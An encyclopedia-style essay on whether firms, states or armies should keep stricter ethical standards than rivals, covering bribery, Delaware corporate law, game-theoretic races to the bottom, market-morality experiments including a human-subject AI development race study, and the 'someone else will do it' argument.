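# Whether to Keep a Higher Ethical Standard Than Rivals Who Behave Worse

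## What the question asks and the ideas needed to answer it

A person, company or state that follows stricter rules than its rivals may be at a disadvantage. Whether it should keep those rules anyway is a question in moral philosophy, business ethics and the ethics of war. A higher standard here means a rule of conduct stricter than the one a rival follows in the same field, whether or not the law requires the stricter rule.

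Suppose a construction firm is bidding to build a port in a country where the other bidders bribe the officials who award the contract. It can bribe them too, or it can bid honestly and expect to lose. Or suppose an army's enemy fires on towns and markets to break the population's will. The army's commanders can do the same to the enemy's towns, or they can attack only military targets and give up a method of war that the enemy uses.

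Some people conclude that the firm and the army may relax their standard. Some say they must, because shareholders, employees or citizens depend on the outcome. Others think the rival's conduct has little or no effect on what the firm and the army are obliged to do. Much of this disagreement is real, but some of it comes from treating separate questions as one.

### Pressure, duty and advantage

The question has three parts. The factual part is whether rivals' misconduct puts pressure on those who behave better. The moral part is whether that misconduct changes what is right. The prudential part is whether keeping the higher standard helps or harms one's own interests over the long run.

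The factual question has no general answer. In *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure*, Hughes imagines a market for widgets in which buyers look only at price and a certain tax costs more than any producer's profit margin. One large producer stops paying the tax and cuts its price. The others must match that price or lose their customers, but if they match it and still pay the tax, they operate at a loss. The pressure is weaker if the cheat is too small to expand, the tax is light, or the honest firm has a brand for which customers will pay extra. Hughes adds that businesspeople may be tempted to deceive themselves about whether a law-abiding firm can survive, which is a good reason to ask for figures when someone uses competition as a justification.

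A banker's testimony shows that these questions can have different answers. Dermot Gleeson, a former chairman of Allied Irish Bank, testified to the Irish parliament in 2015 about the bank's lending before the 2008 financial crisis. Silver and Garofalo, in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, quote him as saying that if the bank had stopped lending, competitors would have met its customers "with glee" within a week. He added that stopping would have damaged the bank less than the crash did. By his account, then, the bank was under intense pressure to keep lending but would have been better off stopping. Whether the lending was wrong is a separate question, and Silver and Garofalo point out that he neither admitted wrongdoing nor quite asked to be excused for it.

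The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* divides academic work in a similar way, with social scientists studying whether ethics pays and philosophers studying what is ethical in business. An answer to one question doesn't settle the other. If honest bidding proved profitable, the construction firm would have an extra reason to bid honestly, but anyone who thinks bribery is wrong already has a reason. Anyone who rests the whole case for honesty on profit has to give it up in any market where bribes pay better.

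Governments also conflate the questions. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores American Competitiveness and Security in FCPA Enforcement* (2025) is a fact sheet on an order pausing enforcement of the American law against bribing foreign officials. In it, the administration complained that overenforcement kept US companies from "practices common among international competitors" and said that strategic advantages in critical minerals and deep-water ports matter to national security. (The pause was temporary. Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026), a law firm's review, records two corporate settlements and an indictment of a third company in the second half of 2025.) The administration's points concern pressure and advantage, and concluding from them that a firm may pay bribes requires a further premise about what advantage can justify.

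### Three kinds of standard

Rules differ in what they are for, and this affects how much a rival's conduct could matter to them.

Some prohibitions protect third parties. A family in an enemy town has not shelled anybody, and it is hard to see why its claim not to be shelled should weaken because its government has shelled civilians. Much of the law of war binds an army for this reason, whatever the enemy does. People who defend strict standards usually start from cases like this one. Their opponents reply that strict standards can also harm third parties, since a scrupulous army that loses may leave more civilians under the control of a brutal one.

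Conventions are different because they work only when enough people share them. Driving on the left is a pure example. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, thought something similar about the rules that let people live in peace. In his view, anyone who keeps them where nobody else does merely becomes "prey to others". The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found another example in Shasta County, California, where ranchers' customs about who builds and maintains fences differed greatly from the law. Hughes thinks the ranchers were justified in following the custom, whether it required more of them than the law did or less.

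Philosophers call good deeds beyond duty supererogatory. The modern discussion began in 1958, when J. O. Urmson objected to sorting all acts into the obligatory, the permitted and the forbidden. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others does something admirable that nobody could have demanded of him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) describes duties as relatively fixed, with clear criteria of violation, and ideals as open-ended. A company that pays far above a decent wage and trims the excess when a cheaper rival appears may therefore disappoint its workers without wronging them. Luther and Calvin, however, held that no human being can do even all that duty requires, let alone more.

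Many rules fit more than one of these descriptions, and an argument about rivals is often an argument about which description fits. Among bidders, a ban on bribery works like a rule of fair play, and it handicaps those who obey it when others don't. For the citizens who will pay for the port, the ban is a protection against officials who sell public contracts. The White House treats the ban purely as a rule among competitors when it complains of an "uneven playing field". Hughes, by contrast, describes tax evasion as theft from the public, so a competitor's evasion doesn't justify a firm's own, even though firms may see tax as a burden they should share equally or not at all.

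### Partial compliance and two games

Philosophers call it partial compliance when some people bound by a rule follow it and others do not. This undermines a familiar argument for obeying rules, which is that breaking them is unfair to those who obey. If nearly all passengers buy a ticket, someone who jumps the turnstile free rides on the rest. But once many people cheat, Hughes observes, each person must choose between contributing to unfairness and being a victim of it, and can no longer decide which to prefer by appealing to fairness alone.

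Someone who then breaks the rule may call this a defensive violation, meaning that they aim to avoid being exploited by those already breaking it, not to gain an advantage over those who keep it. The distinction is useful, but in a market with several firms one act can easily do both. A shop that hides its cash takings because one competitor does so also undercuts the competitors who still pay tax on theirs.

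Two simple models from game theory describe the pressure more exactly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, police have arrested two people for robbing a bank, and a prosecutor offers each the same deal separately. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences on a lesser charge. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. If the prisoners are instead rival firms, and confessing is lowering a standard, the result is a race to the bottom, in which every firm ends up with a lower standard than they would all have chosen together.

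The assurance game, also known as the stag hunt, looks similar but has different stable outcomes. Two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, and either can leave and catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag if the other stays and the hare if the other leaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that mutual cooperation and mutual desertion are both stable, because neither hunter gains by being the only one to switch.

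What it takes to get rivals to behave well depends on which game they are in. In a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, proof that the rival will behave well does not help, because a company gains by cheating even an honest rival. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a fine or the prospect of facing the same rival again next year. In an assurance game, trustworthy evidence that the rival intends to behave well is enough. A company that says it would behave better if its competitors did is claiming to be in an assurance game, and it is fair to ask whether it would keep its word or undercut them once they had improved.

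The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes ordinary free-riders from a worse kind of cheat, the foul-dealer. A free-rider enjoys a shared benefit without contributing to it. A foul-dealer exploits others' restraint and leaves them worse off than if nobody had shown any. Pettit's example is disarmament, where a lone holdout can subjugate everybody who laid down weapons. The encyclopedia notes that such cases often arise among competitors who have forgone unfair advantages. The bidder and the army may well face foul-dealers, while the passenger who buys a ticket as others jump the turnstile faces only free-riders.

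None of this settles what anyone ought to do. In the original story, two suspected bank robbers cooperate by keeping quiet, though the bank would presumably prefer them to confess. The payoffs cover only the players, so they leave out the family in the shelled town and the taxpayers who fund the port. Silver and Garofalo make the related objection that showing competitors are caught in a prisoner's dilemma does not by itself explain why this should excuse them.

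### Justification and excuse

Suppose the honest bidder gives in and pays. Its defenders could offer a justification, which shows that the act was not wrong, or an excuse, which grants that it was wrong but reduces the blame. Silver and Garofalo illustrate excuse with Jill, who spoons poison into Mary's tea from a bag labelled as sugar. Jill has wronged Mary, but nobody can infer that she meant harm. Similarly, a firm that does wrong because its survival is at stake may have shown no ill will towards the people it harmed.

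Philosophers who agree that competitive pressure matters disagree about whether it justifies lower standards or only excuses them. Green, in *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* (1991), defended the stronger claim, proposing five conditions under which people are justified in joining a widespread but undesirable practice. Joseph Heath, a Canadian philosopher of business, treats firms under such pressure as excused. Silver and Garofalo lean towards excuse but don't claim to have settled the matter, and they find Hobbes unclear on it. Hobbes allowed people who cannot get peace to use the advantages of war, which sounds like justification, but he also insisted that the laws of peace still bind them in conscience, which sounds more like excuse.

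A firm with a justification for paying bribes can plan to pay them next year and tell other firms that they may do the same. With only an excuse, it has still done wrong and has reason to make amends and get out of the situation that led to it. An excuse also applies only to whoever was under the pressure. Silver and Garofalo argue that competition alone does not excuse most people inside a company, because in a functioning welfare state the firm's failure does not threaten their vital interests. The company itself could have an excuse only if companies can bear moral responsibility, which philosophers dispute.

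### The range of answers

One answer is to match the rival. This appeals to governments and firms that face less scrupulous foreign competitors, as it did to the White House in 2025. It also has philosophical support. Albert Carr argued in 1968 that business has its own moral rules, which permit bluffing in a negotiation. Kurt Baier, whom Green quotes, reasoned that if the only point of refraining from a practice is to avert bad consequences, and others will bring them about regardless, "there is no reason why I should make a sacrifice". Green adds that going along with the practice may sometimes be required, not just permitted, when a manager is responsible for people whom a refusal would harm.

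Matching is probably more common as a habit than as a doctrine. In *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity*, Schwitzgebel (2018) conjectures that most people aim to be about as good as their peers rather than to meet fixed standards. He cites an experiment at Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where 8.0 per cent of visitors took wood after reading a sign that said many earlier visitors had done so, compared with 1.7 per cent after a plain request not to. He points out that 92 per cent of the first group still took nothing, and warns that the size and replicability of effects in this literature are in doubt. He considers the habit somewhat bad, though not terrible, and rejects the defence that fairness requires no one to do more than their peers do.

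Others, at the opposite end, would keep the standard whatever happens. Kantians, who test a policy by asking whether one could endorse everybody acting on it, are the most likely to hold this view. Hughes comes close to it, arguing that a business must obey property, tax and similar laws when its competitors cheat, even if obedience ruins it. But he makes exceptions, notably where obedience would cost people their only possible livelihood and therefore their lives, and he limits the argument to laws that settle who may use which resources.

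A view between these positions is that a minimum standard applies however rivals behave, but conduct above that minimum may be adjusted in response to them. Many business ethicists hold some version of this view and disagree mainly about where the minimum lies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Thomas Carson lets negotiators misstate their bargaining position in self-defence, but only if they have good reason to believe that the other side is misstating its own. Green counts going out of business as a harm that can help to justify joining a bad practice, but also asks what the practice would encourage if it became a publicly known rule. Silver and Garofalo excuse only violations that protect vital interests, not those motivated by a wish to get ahead or to avoid looking like a sucker.

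The remaining answer is to keep the standard while working to make the rival follow it too. Hobbes's remedy for insecurity was a common authority strong enough to enforce the rules on everybody, and people who see the problem as weak enforcement still reason this way. Hughes lists what a law-abiding firm can try: suing the lawbreaker, lobbying for stricter enforcement, or shaming it publicly so that customers leave. He concedes that these may all fail, particularly against offences that are hard to detect, such as hiding cash income. The firm also has to stay in business until the lawsuit or the new rule takes effect. How hard that is depends on how strongly competition pulls standards down.

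## How competition can pull standards down, and how often it does

### From New Jersey charters to Delaware law

The phrase "race to the bottom" comes from an argument about American company law. A company in the United States can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law governs how the company's managers treat its shareholders. The state collects a fee, so it has a reason to offer whatever law companies want.

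In a 1933 dissent, US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis described how states had loosened their company laws as they competed for corporations. The case, *Liggett v. Lee*, concerned a Florida law that charged chain stores higher licence fees than independent shops, and Brandeis used it to explain how companies had become so large. States had once limited how much capital a company could raise and what business it could do. According to the opinion, New York capped the capital of business corporations at $2 million until 1881, then at $5 million until it abolished the cap in 1890. By then companies were leaving for New Jersey, which had looser rules and let one company own shares in another. In 1892 New York's governor approved a special charter for General Electric, on the ground that the company would otherwise go to New Jersey, and the legislature loosened the general law later that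 year. Companies kept leaving. New Jersey gained 1,336 new corporations in the first seven months of 1899, and by 1904 the country's seven largest trusts were all New Jersey companies.

Brandeis wrote that the race among states to attract companies "was one not of diligence but of laxity." In his account, New York and the other industrial states relaxed their old limits because they expected to lose the companies otherwise, along with the revenue and control that came with them, and not because they had decided the limits were mistaken.

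William Cary, a law professor who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, revived the idea in 1974 and called it a "race for the bottom". Delaware had by then replaced New Jersey as the state where companies preferred to incorporate. *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano, 2014) reports that Delaware drew an average of 17 per cent of its tax revenue from incorporations between 1966 and 2000. Cary argued that because managers choose where a company incorporates, Delaware wrote its law to please them at shareholders' expense. He wanted a federal minimum standard.

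Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that Cary had left out the investors. If a state's law lets managers cheat shareholders, investors will pay less for shares in companies incorporated there. Those companies will then find it more expensive to raise money and be easier to take over, and their managers may lose their jobs after a takeover. Managers therefore have a reason to choose a state whose law investors trust, and competition between states becomes a race to the top.

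Economists tested this using share prices. Romano counts eight studies of companies that moved from one state to another, and in all of them share prices rose around the move, by an average of 1.28 per cent. Robert Daines found that between 1981 and 1996, the market value of Delaware companies relative to the cost of replacing their assets was about 5 per cent higher than that of similar companies elsewhere. A later study, covering 1991 to 2000, found a difference of 2.8 per cent, but none in the final years. SMU Cox Corporate Governance Initiative's *Corporate Law History* (2026), a review of the debate, describes later work suggesting that companies that were already better had chosen Delaware and that the measure of value was unreliable.

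These results are hard to reconcile with Cary's claim that Delaware fleeces shareholders. They are weaker evidence that competition has raised standards overall. If every state had loosened its law, the change in a company's share price when it moved between two of them would not measure how far standards had fallen in all of them. Brandeis also worried about the power of giant companies over workers, small traders and governments, which share prices mostly don't measure.

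Romano, who largely sides with Winter, concedes that state competition worked badly in takeover law. Many states passed laws protecting managers against hostile bids, often at the request of a local company facing one. The broadest study, of 40 such laws in 26 states, found that they lowered share prices by about 0.4 per cent. Delaware passed its law late and made it mild. When Pennsylvania passed an unusually harsh law, investors pressed companies to opt out, and most publicly traded companies did.

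Others doubt that there is much of a race between states. Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar argued in 2002 that no state except Delaware makes a serious effort to attract companies. Romano answers that other states compete defensively, copying Delaware's changes so they can keep the companies they have. Roe argues in *Delaware's Competition* (2003) that Delaware's main competitor is the federal government, which can take over any issue the state handles badly.

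The question came up again in January 2024, when a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's Tesla pay package. Tesla reincorporated in Texas that June. After Meta disclosed that it might leave Delaware too, the state passed a law in March 2025 that gave directors and controlling shareholders a way to get legal protection for deals in which they have a personal interest. Bloomberg Government's *Delaware High Court Seals Musk-Induced Corporate Law Power Shift* (2026) reports that the state's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, having already restored Musk's pay.

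Shares in the thousand largest Delaware companies fell by about 1.4 per cent around the announcement of that law, a loss of roughly $700 billion, according to a study cited by the SMU Cox Corporate Governance Initiative. Cary would have predicted such a fall. Yet the initiative's own figures for 47 announced moves between states show an average change of −0.22 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Nor have many companies moved. *The race for corporate America* (Anderson, 2026) counts 29 announced moves to Nevada and Texas by the middle of 2026, against 36 in all of 2025, while two-thirds of American companies remained in Delaware. Supporters of the law say it stopped companies from leaving, while opponents say few were ever going to leave. In either case, Delaware changed its law when few companies had left, because it feared that more would.

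### The mechanism in numbers

Two firms can stand in for New York and New Jersey. Each pays for a safeguard, such as a filter on a factory chimney, and must decide whether to keep it without knowing what the other will do. The table shows one firm's profit in each situation, and the figures are the same for the other firm.

| What the firm and its rival do | A lone cutter earns 13 | A lone cutter earns 9 | A lone cutter earns 13, but every cutter pays a fine of 4 |
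|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the safeguard | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The firm cuts, the rival keeps | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| The firm keeps, the rival cuts | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both cut | 8 | 8 | 4 |

When a firm that removes its filter alone earns 13 and nobody pays a fine, both firms have a reason to remove their filters. If the rival keeps its filter, the firm earns 10 by keeping its own and 13 by removing it. If the rival removes its filter, the firm earns 6 by keeping its own and 8 by removing it. The rival faces the same choice, so both remove their filters and earn 8 each, though they would have earned 10 each if both had kept them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the firms reach the bad outcome without any misunderstanding or malice.

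Now suppose that a firm that cuts alone earns only 9, perhaps because some customers leave when they find out. The firm then prefers to keep its filter if the rival does, since it earns 10 rather than 9, but still prefers to cut if the rival cuts, since it earns 8 rather than 6. This is now an assurance game, in which the firm's choice depends on what it expects the rival to do.

Whether a firm earns more by keeping its filter depends on *p*, the probability that its rival keeps its own. Keeping the filter earns 10*p* + 6(1 − *p*), or 6 + 4*p*, on average. Cutting it earns 9*p* + 8(1 − *p*), or 8 + *p*. Keeping is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds. A firm that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to behave well will cut, expecting 8.6 instead of 8.4. So two firms that would both rather keep their filters can still end up without them because neither is sure enough of the other,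 though an inspection they both trust might be enough to prevent this.

A large enough fine makes keeping the filter the better choice whatever the rival does. If every firm that cuts its filter pays a fine of 4, a firm that cuts alone earns 9 instead of 13, less than the 10 it would earn by keeping the filter. If the rival cuts too, the firm earns 4 by cutting and 6 by keeping. Any fine above 3 has this effect, because 3 is the most a firm can gain by cutting.

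The fine also has to be likely. If inspectors catch only half of cutters, a fine of 4 costs a cutter 2 on average, and a lone cutter still expects to earn 11. The fine would have to be more than 6 to deter cutting. It must also apply to both firms. If the law binds only one of them, that firm keeps its filter and earns 6 while its unregulated rival cuts and earns 13. American companies make essentially this complaint about foreign competitors who pay bribes. The regulated firm would be better off if its government abolished the fine, and better off still if both governments imposed it.

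### When owners can no longer afford their principles

The firms in the table care only about profit. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), the economist Andrei Shleifer considers owners who also care about behaving well. He treats ethical conduct as a normal good, meaning something people buy more of as their income rises and less of as it falls. An owner who refuses to employ children is, in effect, spending part of her profit on her principles. If a competitor hires children, its costs fall and it lowers its prices, which reduces her income. She then becomes less willing to spend money on her principles, though she is no greedier than before.

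The numbers in the table can illustrate this. Suppose an owner who earns 10 would sacrifice up to 4 to keep her filter. Cutting alone would earn her only 3 more, so she keeps it. Then her rival cuts and her profit drops to 6. At that income she would sacrifice only 1 to keep the filter, but keeping it costs her 2, since she would earn 8 without it. She gives it up because she is poorer, even though keeping it costs her less than before.

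Shleifer applied this reasoning to five practices: child labour, corruption, high executive pay, the manipulation of reported earnings, and commercial ventures by universities. His account of corruption is the most precise. An importer who bribes a customs officer to charge less duty can undercut honest importers, which puts pressure on them to bribe too. A bribe for a permit the firm was already entitled to only adds to its costs. But even these bribes can spread if officials have to buy their posts, because honest candidates can't afford the posts.

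The argument implies that profitable firms can keep their standards longer. Shleifer thought that protests could persuade Nike not to employ children because its brand let it charge more than it cost to make shoes. If a subcontractor with no brand and a thin margin did the same, it would go out of business before consumers began to care who made their shoes. He also doubted that regulation would work, particularly where the state is weak.

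Nonetheless, he expected competition to improve conduct in the long run. It makes societies richer, and richer societies pay for better behaviour, both as consumers and by enforcing laws. He also thought that prosperity makes people's moral views less tribal. Both effects are plausible, but he did not estimate their size, and a firm may lose its margin this year while the growth that makes its customers more scrupulous takes decades. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, are more optimistic about ordinary profitable suppliers, though they too think that intense competition may lower the standards of highly ethical ones.

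### Mice, markets and an imaginary race

In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech published the best-known experiment on whether markets make people behave worse. Participants in Germany could take ten euros and let a healthy laboratory mouse die, or take nothing and save it. The mice were surplus animals that the laboratory would have killed without the experiment. About 46 per cent of those who decided alone took the money. Other participants bargained with a buyer over the mouse's life, and about 72 per cent of these sellers were willing to let it die for ten euros or less. In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, about 76 per cent of sellers were willing to do so.

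That big difference may not be due to markets. People deciding alone chose once, whereas the traders went through several rounds. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir later reproduced the gap between single decisions and market trading, but found that people who made repeated decisions alone behaved much like the traders. If they are right, repetition weakened the participants' scruples, and a market is only one of many places where people repeatedly face the same temptation.

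In a different market experiment, published earlier, in 2015, Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao let sellers make a product either cheaply, which took money from a third person who had no say, or at a higher cost without harming anyone. In Switzerland, many buyers and sellers kept choosing the harmless product, and buyers paid more for it, even when the experimenters added competing sellers or told buyers less about the products. In China the harmful product was much more common, although Chinese and Swiss participants showed similar concern for others when no market was involved. Competition therefore doesn't inevitably drive standards down, even when lower standards save money, and the same rules can produce different results in different places.

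Any one of these designs could be unusual, so Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, asked independent research teams to design their own experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. Huber and colleagues picked 45 of the designs at random and assigned about 18,000 people to them. Competition made behaviour worse on average, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. An effect that small would go unnoticed in daily life. A random person from the competitive group would behave less morally than a random person from the comparison group about 52 per cent of the time.

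Huber and colleagues found that results differed across the 45 designs by substantially more than chance would explain, so a researcher's choice of design strongly influences the answer. This is a good reason not to rely heavily on the mouse experiment. It is also a reason not to dismiss competition as harmless, because the effect can be small on average but large in particular settings. Most laboratory experiments also involve small sums, last less than an hour, and put nobody's business at risk.

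*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) is closer to the race in the table, because its participants could respond to what a rival had just done. Pairs of people played online as companies competing to develop a technology. In each round they chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2. A winner who had made unsafe choices risked losing everything, and the risk rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

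In a single round, two unsafe players earn 2 units each and two safe players earn only 1, so the rewards do not form a prisoner's dilemma. The danger comes at the end of the race. Over a race of average length, two players who are always safe can expect 59 units each. Two who are always unsafe can expect about 61 each if the maximum risk is 10 per cent, but only 27 if it is 60 per cent and 7 if it is 90 per cent. At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, a player who is always unsafe against an always safe rival can expect about 49, less than the 59 from both being safe. If these were the only two strategies, that would be an assurance game. But players can change course in any round, and a single unsafe step is enough to beat someone who is safe throughout.

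After the opening round, participants chose the unsafe option 58 per cent of the time on average. Contrary to the researchers' preregistered predictions, people were as reckless when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and their general appetite for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played.

The rival's previous move did predict unsafe choices. In the fullest statistical models, when the two players were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds that the participant would now be unsafe were about 1.8 or 1.9 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, participants who had fallen behind were more likely to be unsafe, but this was barely significant in one of the two fullest models (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p =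 0.113). When a participant had just been unsafe and the rival safe, the estimates suggest that participants who were ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

Every participant in the experiment had a rival, so it cannot show whether competition made people less safe than they would have been alone. The risk also fell only on the person who took it, whereas a factory's smoke harms the neighbours. The experiment does suggest that people copy a rival who cuts corners, which is how a race to lower standards would spread once somebody started it.

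### Garages and governments

Field studies lack the control of a laboratory but have real money at stake. One of the largest, *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett and colleagues, 2013), examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. Under government rules, garages are supposed to fail cars that pollute too much, but owners want their cars to pass. Garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars, and they were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

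Garages do not choose their locations at random, so differences between neighbourhoods could explain some of this pattern. Still, the loss of customers is the pressure that the theory predicts. Limits on test prices probably made matters worse, because garages that can't compete on price have more reason to compete on leniency, which harms people who breathe the exhaust but have no part in the transaction.

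Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati looked for a similar process between governments by studying labour standards in 135 countries from 1985 to 2002. They found that a country's standards tended to fall when standards fell in other countries. The link was stronger for the enforcement of labour laws than for the laws themselves, and strongest among countries whose standards were already low. A government that wants to attract factories can leave its laws as they are and employ fewer inspectors. This is politically easier than repealing a law, and outsiders are less likely to notice.

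This kind of link can also pull standards up. If countries follow each other, better enforcement in one should encourage better enforcement in others. The study is therefore good evidence that governments react to one another, but weaker evidence that their standards must end up at the bottom. Imitation is also difficult to separate from shocks that hit many countries at once, such as a debt crisis.

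Daniel Drezner, a political scientist, argued in 2000 that the race to the bottom in labour and environmental standards was a myth. If the theory were right, countries that opened themselves to trade and foreign investment should have cut their standards across the board, and he found no sign that they had. When multinational companies choose where to build, they also consider factors such as the size of the local market, the quality of the roads and the skills of the workforce. The cost of meeting a pollution rule is often small by comparison, so a government gains little by abolishing it.

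Drezner's argument works well against the claim that globalization forces every country to lower every standard. It doesn't rule out a narrower race to the bottom among countries that compete for the same garment factories and have little else to offer. Davies and Vadlamannati later found the strongest effects in roughly that group.

David Vogel went further in his 1995 book *Trading Up*, arguing that trade can raise standards. His main example was California, which set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. Carmakers could not afford to lose such a large market, so they built cars that met its limits, and other states later adopted similar rules. Vogel called this the California effect, in contrast to the Delaware effect that Cary had described. Once a manufacturer has paid to meet a strict standard, it has a reason to want it adopted elsewhere, where competitors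 may not yet meet it.

The California effect works best for standards that concern the product itself. An inspector at the border can test a car's exhaust but can't tell from a shirt how many hours the person who sewed it had worked. A country with a large market can try to regulate how foreign goods are made, but it has to rely on audits and documents, which are easier to fake than the product itself.

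### When a race occurs

Competition starts a race to lower standards only if cutting them is profitable. The saving must be large compared with profit margins, as in Hughes's widget market, and the firm that cuts must be able to take its rivals' customers. Often these conditions aren't met. For example, a safeguard that costs a fraction of one per cent of the price will rarely decide who wins a contract.

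Who bears the harm also matters. Winter's argument about company law relies on investors being able to anticipate a bad law and pay less for the shares. Somebody who lives downwind of a factory has no comparable protection, since she doesn't buy its products and so can't push down its prices. Competition is most likely to lower standards when customers want the lower standard, as the New York motorists did. It is less likely to do so when customers dislike the lower standard and can tell which firms have adopted it, like the Swiss buyers who paid extra for the harmless product.

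How easily a company can leave also matters. A company can change its state of incorporation with a shareholder vote and some paperwork, without moving any employees, so a state that depends on incorporation fees has to take the threat of leaving seriously. Moving a steelworks is much harder, so the same company may have a great deal of influence over the company law that governs it and much less over the pollution rules where it operates.

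Weak enforcement encourages competing firms to lower their standards even if the law is strict on paper, because honest firms bear the whole cost of the rule while cheats bear only a small risk of a fine. Firms with thin margins are likely to lower their standards first. This is one reason to be cautious about evidence from famous brands and rich universities, whose good behaviour may show only that they can afford it.

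Finally, a race can begin because firms or governments wrongly expect one. In an assurance game, no firm gains by dropping a safeguard that its rival keeps. Yet a firm that is only 60 per cent sure its rival will keep the safeguard will drop its own, and the rival then has reason to do the same. From outside, this looks like a prisoner's dilemma, because both firms have dropped the safeguard and each blames the other.

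## The argument that someone else will do it anyway

The replacement argument is that refusing to do something harmful is pointless because someone else will do it. Suppose the construction firm bidding for the port could easily afford to lose the contract. Its managers might still say that refusing to bribe would achieve nothing, because another bidder would pay the official and the taxpayers would be no better off. Someone who would lose nothing by refusing can't complain of competitive pressure but can still use the replacement argument, because it is about what refusing achieves for the victims. Defenders of the British slave trade used it in Parliament, and Dermot Gleeson came close to it when he testified that other banks would soon have taken his bank's customers.

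The full argument runs as follows:

1. If I refuse, someone else will do it.
2. The harm will then be at least as great as if I had done it.
3. An act is wrong only if it makes things worse than they would otherwise have been.
4. So it is not wrong for me to do it.

The argument makes two factual claims, about whether someone else will step in and how much harm they will do, and a moral claim about what makes an act wrong. The moral claim is a form of consequentialism, the theory that judges acts by their results. Someone can accept both factual claims and still reject the conclusion if they think a killer wrongs his victim even when someone else would have done the killing.

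In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) discussed a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons, and British arms sales to South Africa. He pointed out that a hired killer or a police torturer could use the same defence, since somebody is always willing to take such a job. Few people would accept it from them, but Glover thought the argument was hard to answer for anyone who, like him, judges acts by their results.

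A common retort is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. David Lyons argued that this retort fails once the question describes the act fully. The scientist should ask what would happen if every scientist took such a job whenever an equally qualified colleague would otherwise take it. There would be about as many chemical weapons as before. Some philosophers responded by restricting which facts about other people the description may include. Glover replied that ignoring what others will do can be disastrous. A state that asks only what would happen if every state disarmed may disarm alone, and its enemies may then destroy it.

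### What a refusal prevents

The factual part of the argument comes down to a short sum. Let *h* be the harm if we act, *p* the chance that someone else steps in if we refuse, and *h′* the harm that the other would do. On average, refusing prevents harm of

*h* − *p* × *h′*.

Suppose a company could take a contract to dispose of waste, and its methods would make 100 people ill. If it refuses, there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival will take the contract and make the same number ill. Refusing therefore prevents 100 − 0.9 × 100 = 10 illnesses on average. So a company's refusal can make a difference even when a rival will very probably replace it.

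Suppose the rival is more careless and would make 120 people ill. The sum becomes 100 − 0.9 × 120 = −8, so refusing leads to eight more illnesses on average. Refusing would then help only if the chance of replacement were below 100/120, or about 83 per cent.

People often combine the replacement argument with the excuse that their own share of the harm is too small to matter. Glover answered that excuse with a story about 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each take one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers end up just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that someone who contributes a hundredth of a noticeable harm is responsible for a hundredth of it, which he called the principle of divisibility.

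However, the principle doesn't defeat the replacement argument. If another bandit were waiting to replace any who went home, going home would not save any villager's lunch.

### Why replacement is less certain than it sounds

People who say that someone else will do it usually benefit from being believed, and they seldom estimate how likely it is. There are several reasons to expect it to be less likely than they suggest. A rival may already be at full capacity and able to take on only part of the business. It may need time to hire people or get a licence, and if it starts a year late on a ten-year job with a fixed end date, a tenth of the harm never happens. It may also charge more, so the customer may buy less.

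Ben Kuhn used the economics of supply and demand to make this point about jobs in his blog post *Replaceability arguments are overblown*. If one worker refuses to enter an industry, wages there rise very slightly. The higher wage attracts some other workers, but it also leads employers to hire fewer. In the simplest model, the share of the lost work that others make up is

*p* = *e*ₛ / (*e*ₛ + *e*d),

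where *e*ₛ measures how strongly the number of willing workers responds to the wage and *e*d how strongly employers' hiring does. If both respond equally, *p* is one half. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, commented on the post that one more applicant typically adds between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job. This is a rough range, not a measurement, but it implies that *p* also lies between 0.2 and 0.8.

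The same formula applies to goods. If a dictator will pay almost any price for rifles, *e*d is close to zero and *p* is close to one. The replacement argument is therefore most accurate when the buyer is desperate or very rich and there are many other sellers.

Kuhn also noted that some firms hire every qualified applicant they can find, so nobody replaces a person who refuses a job there. Another commenter doubted that this holds for long, because firms probably raise their hiring standards when applicants are plentiful and lower them when applicants are scarce.

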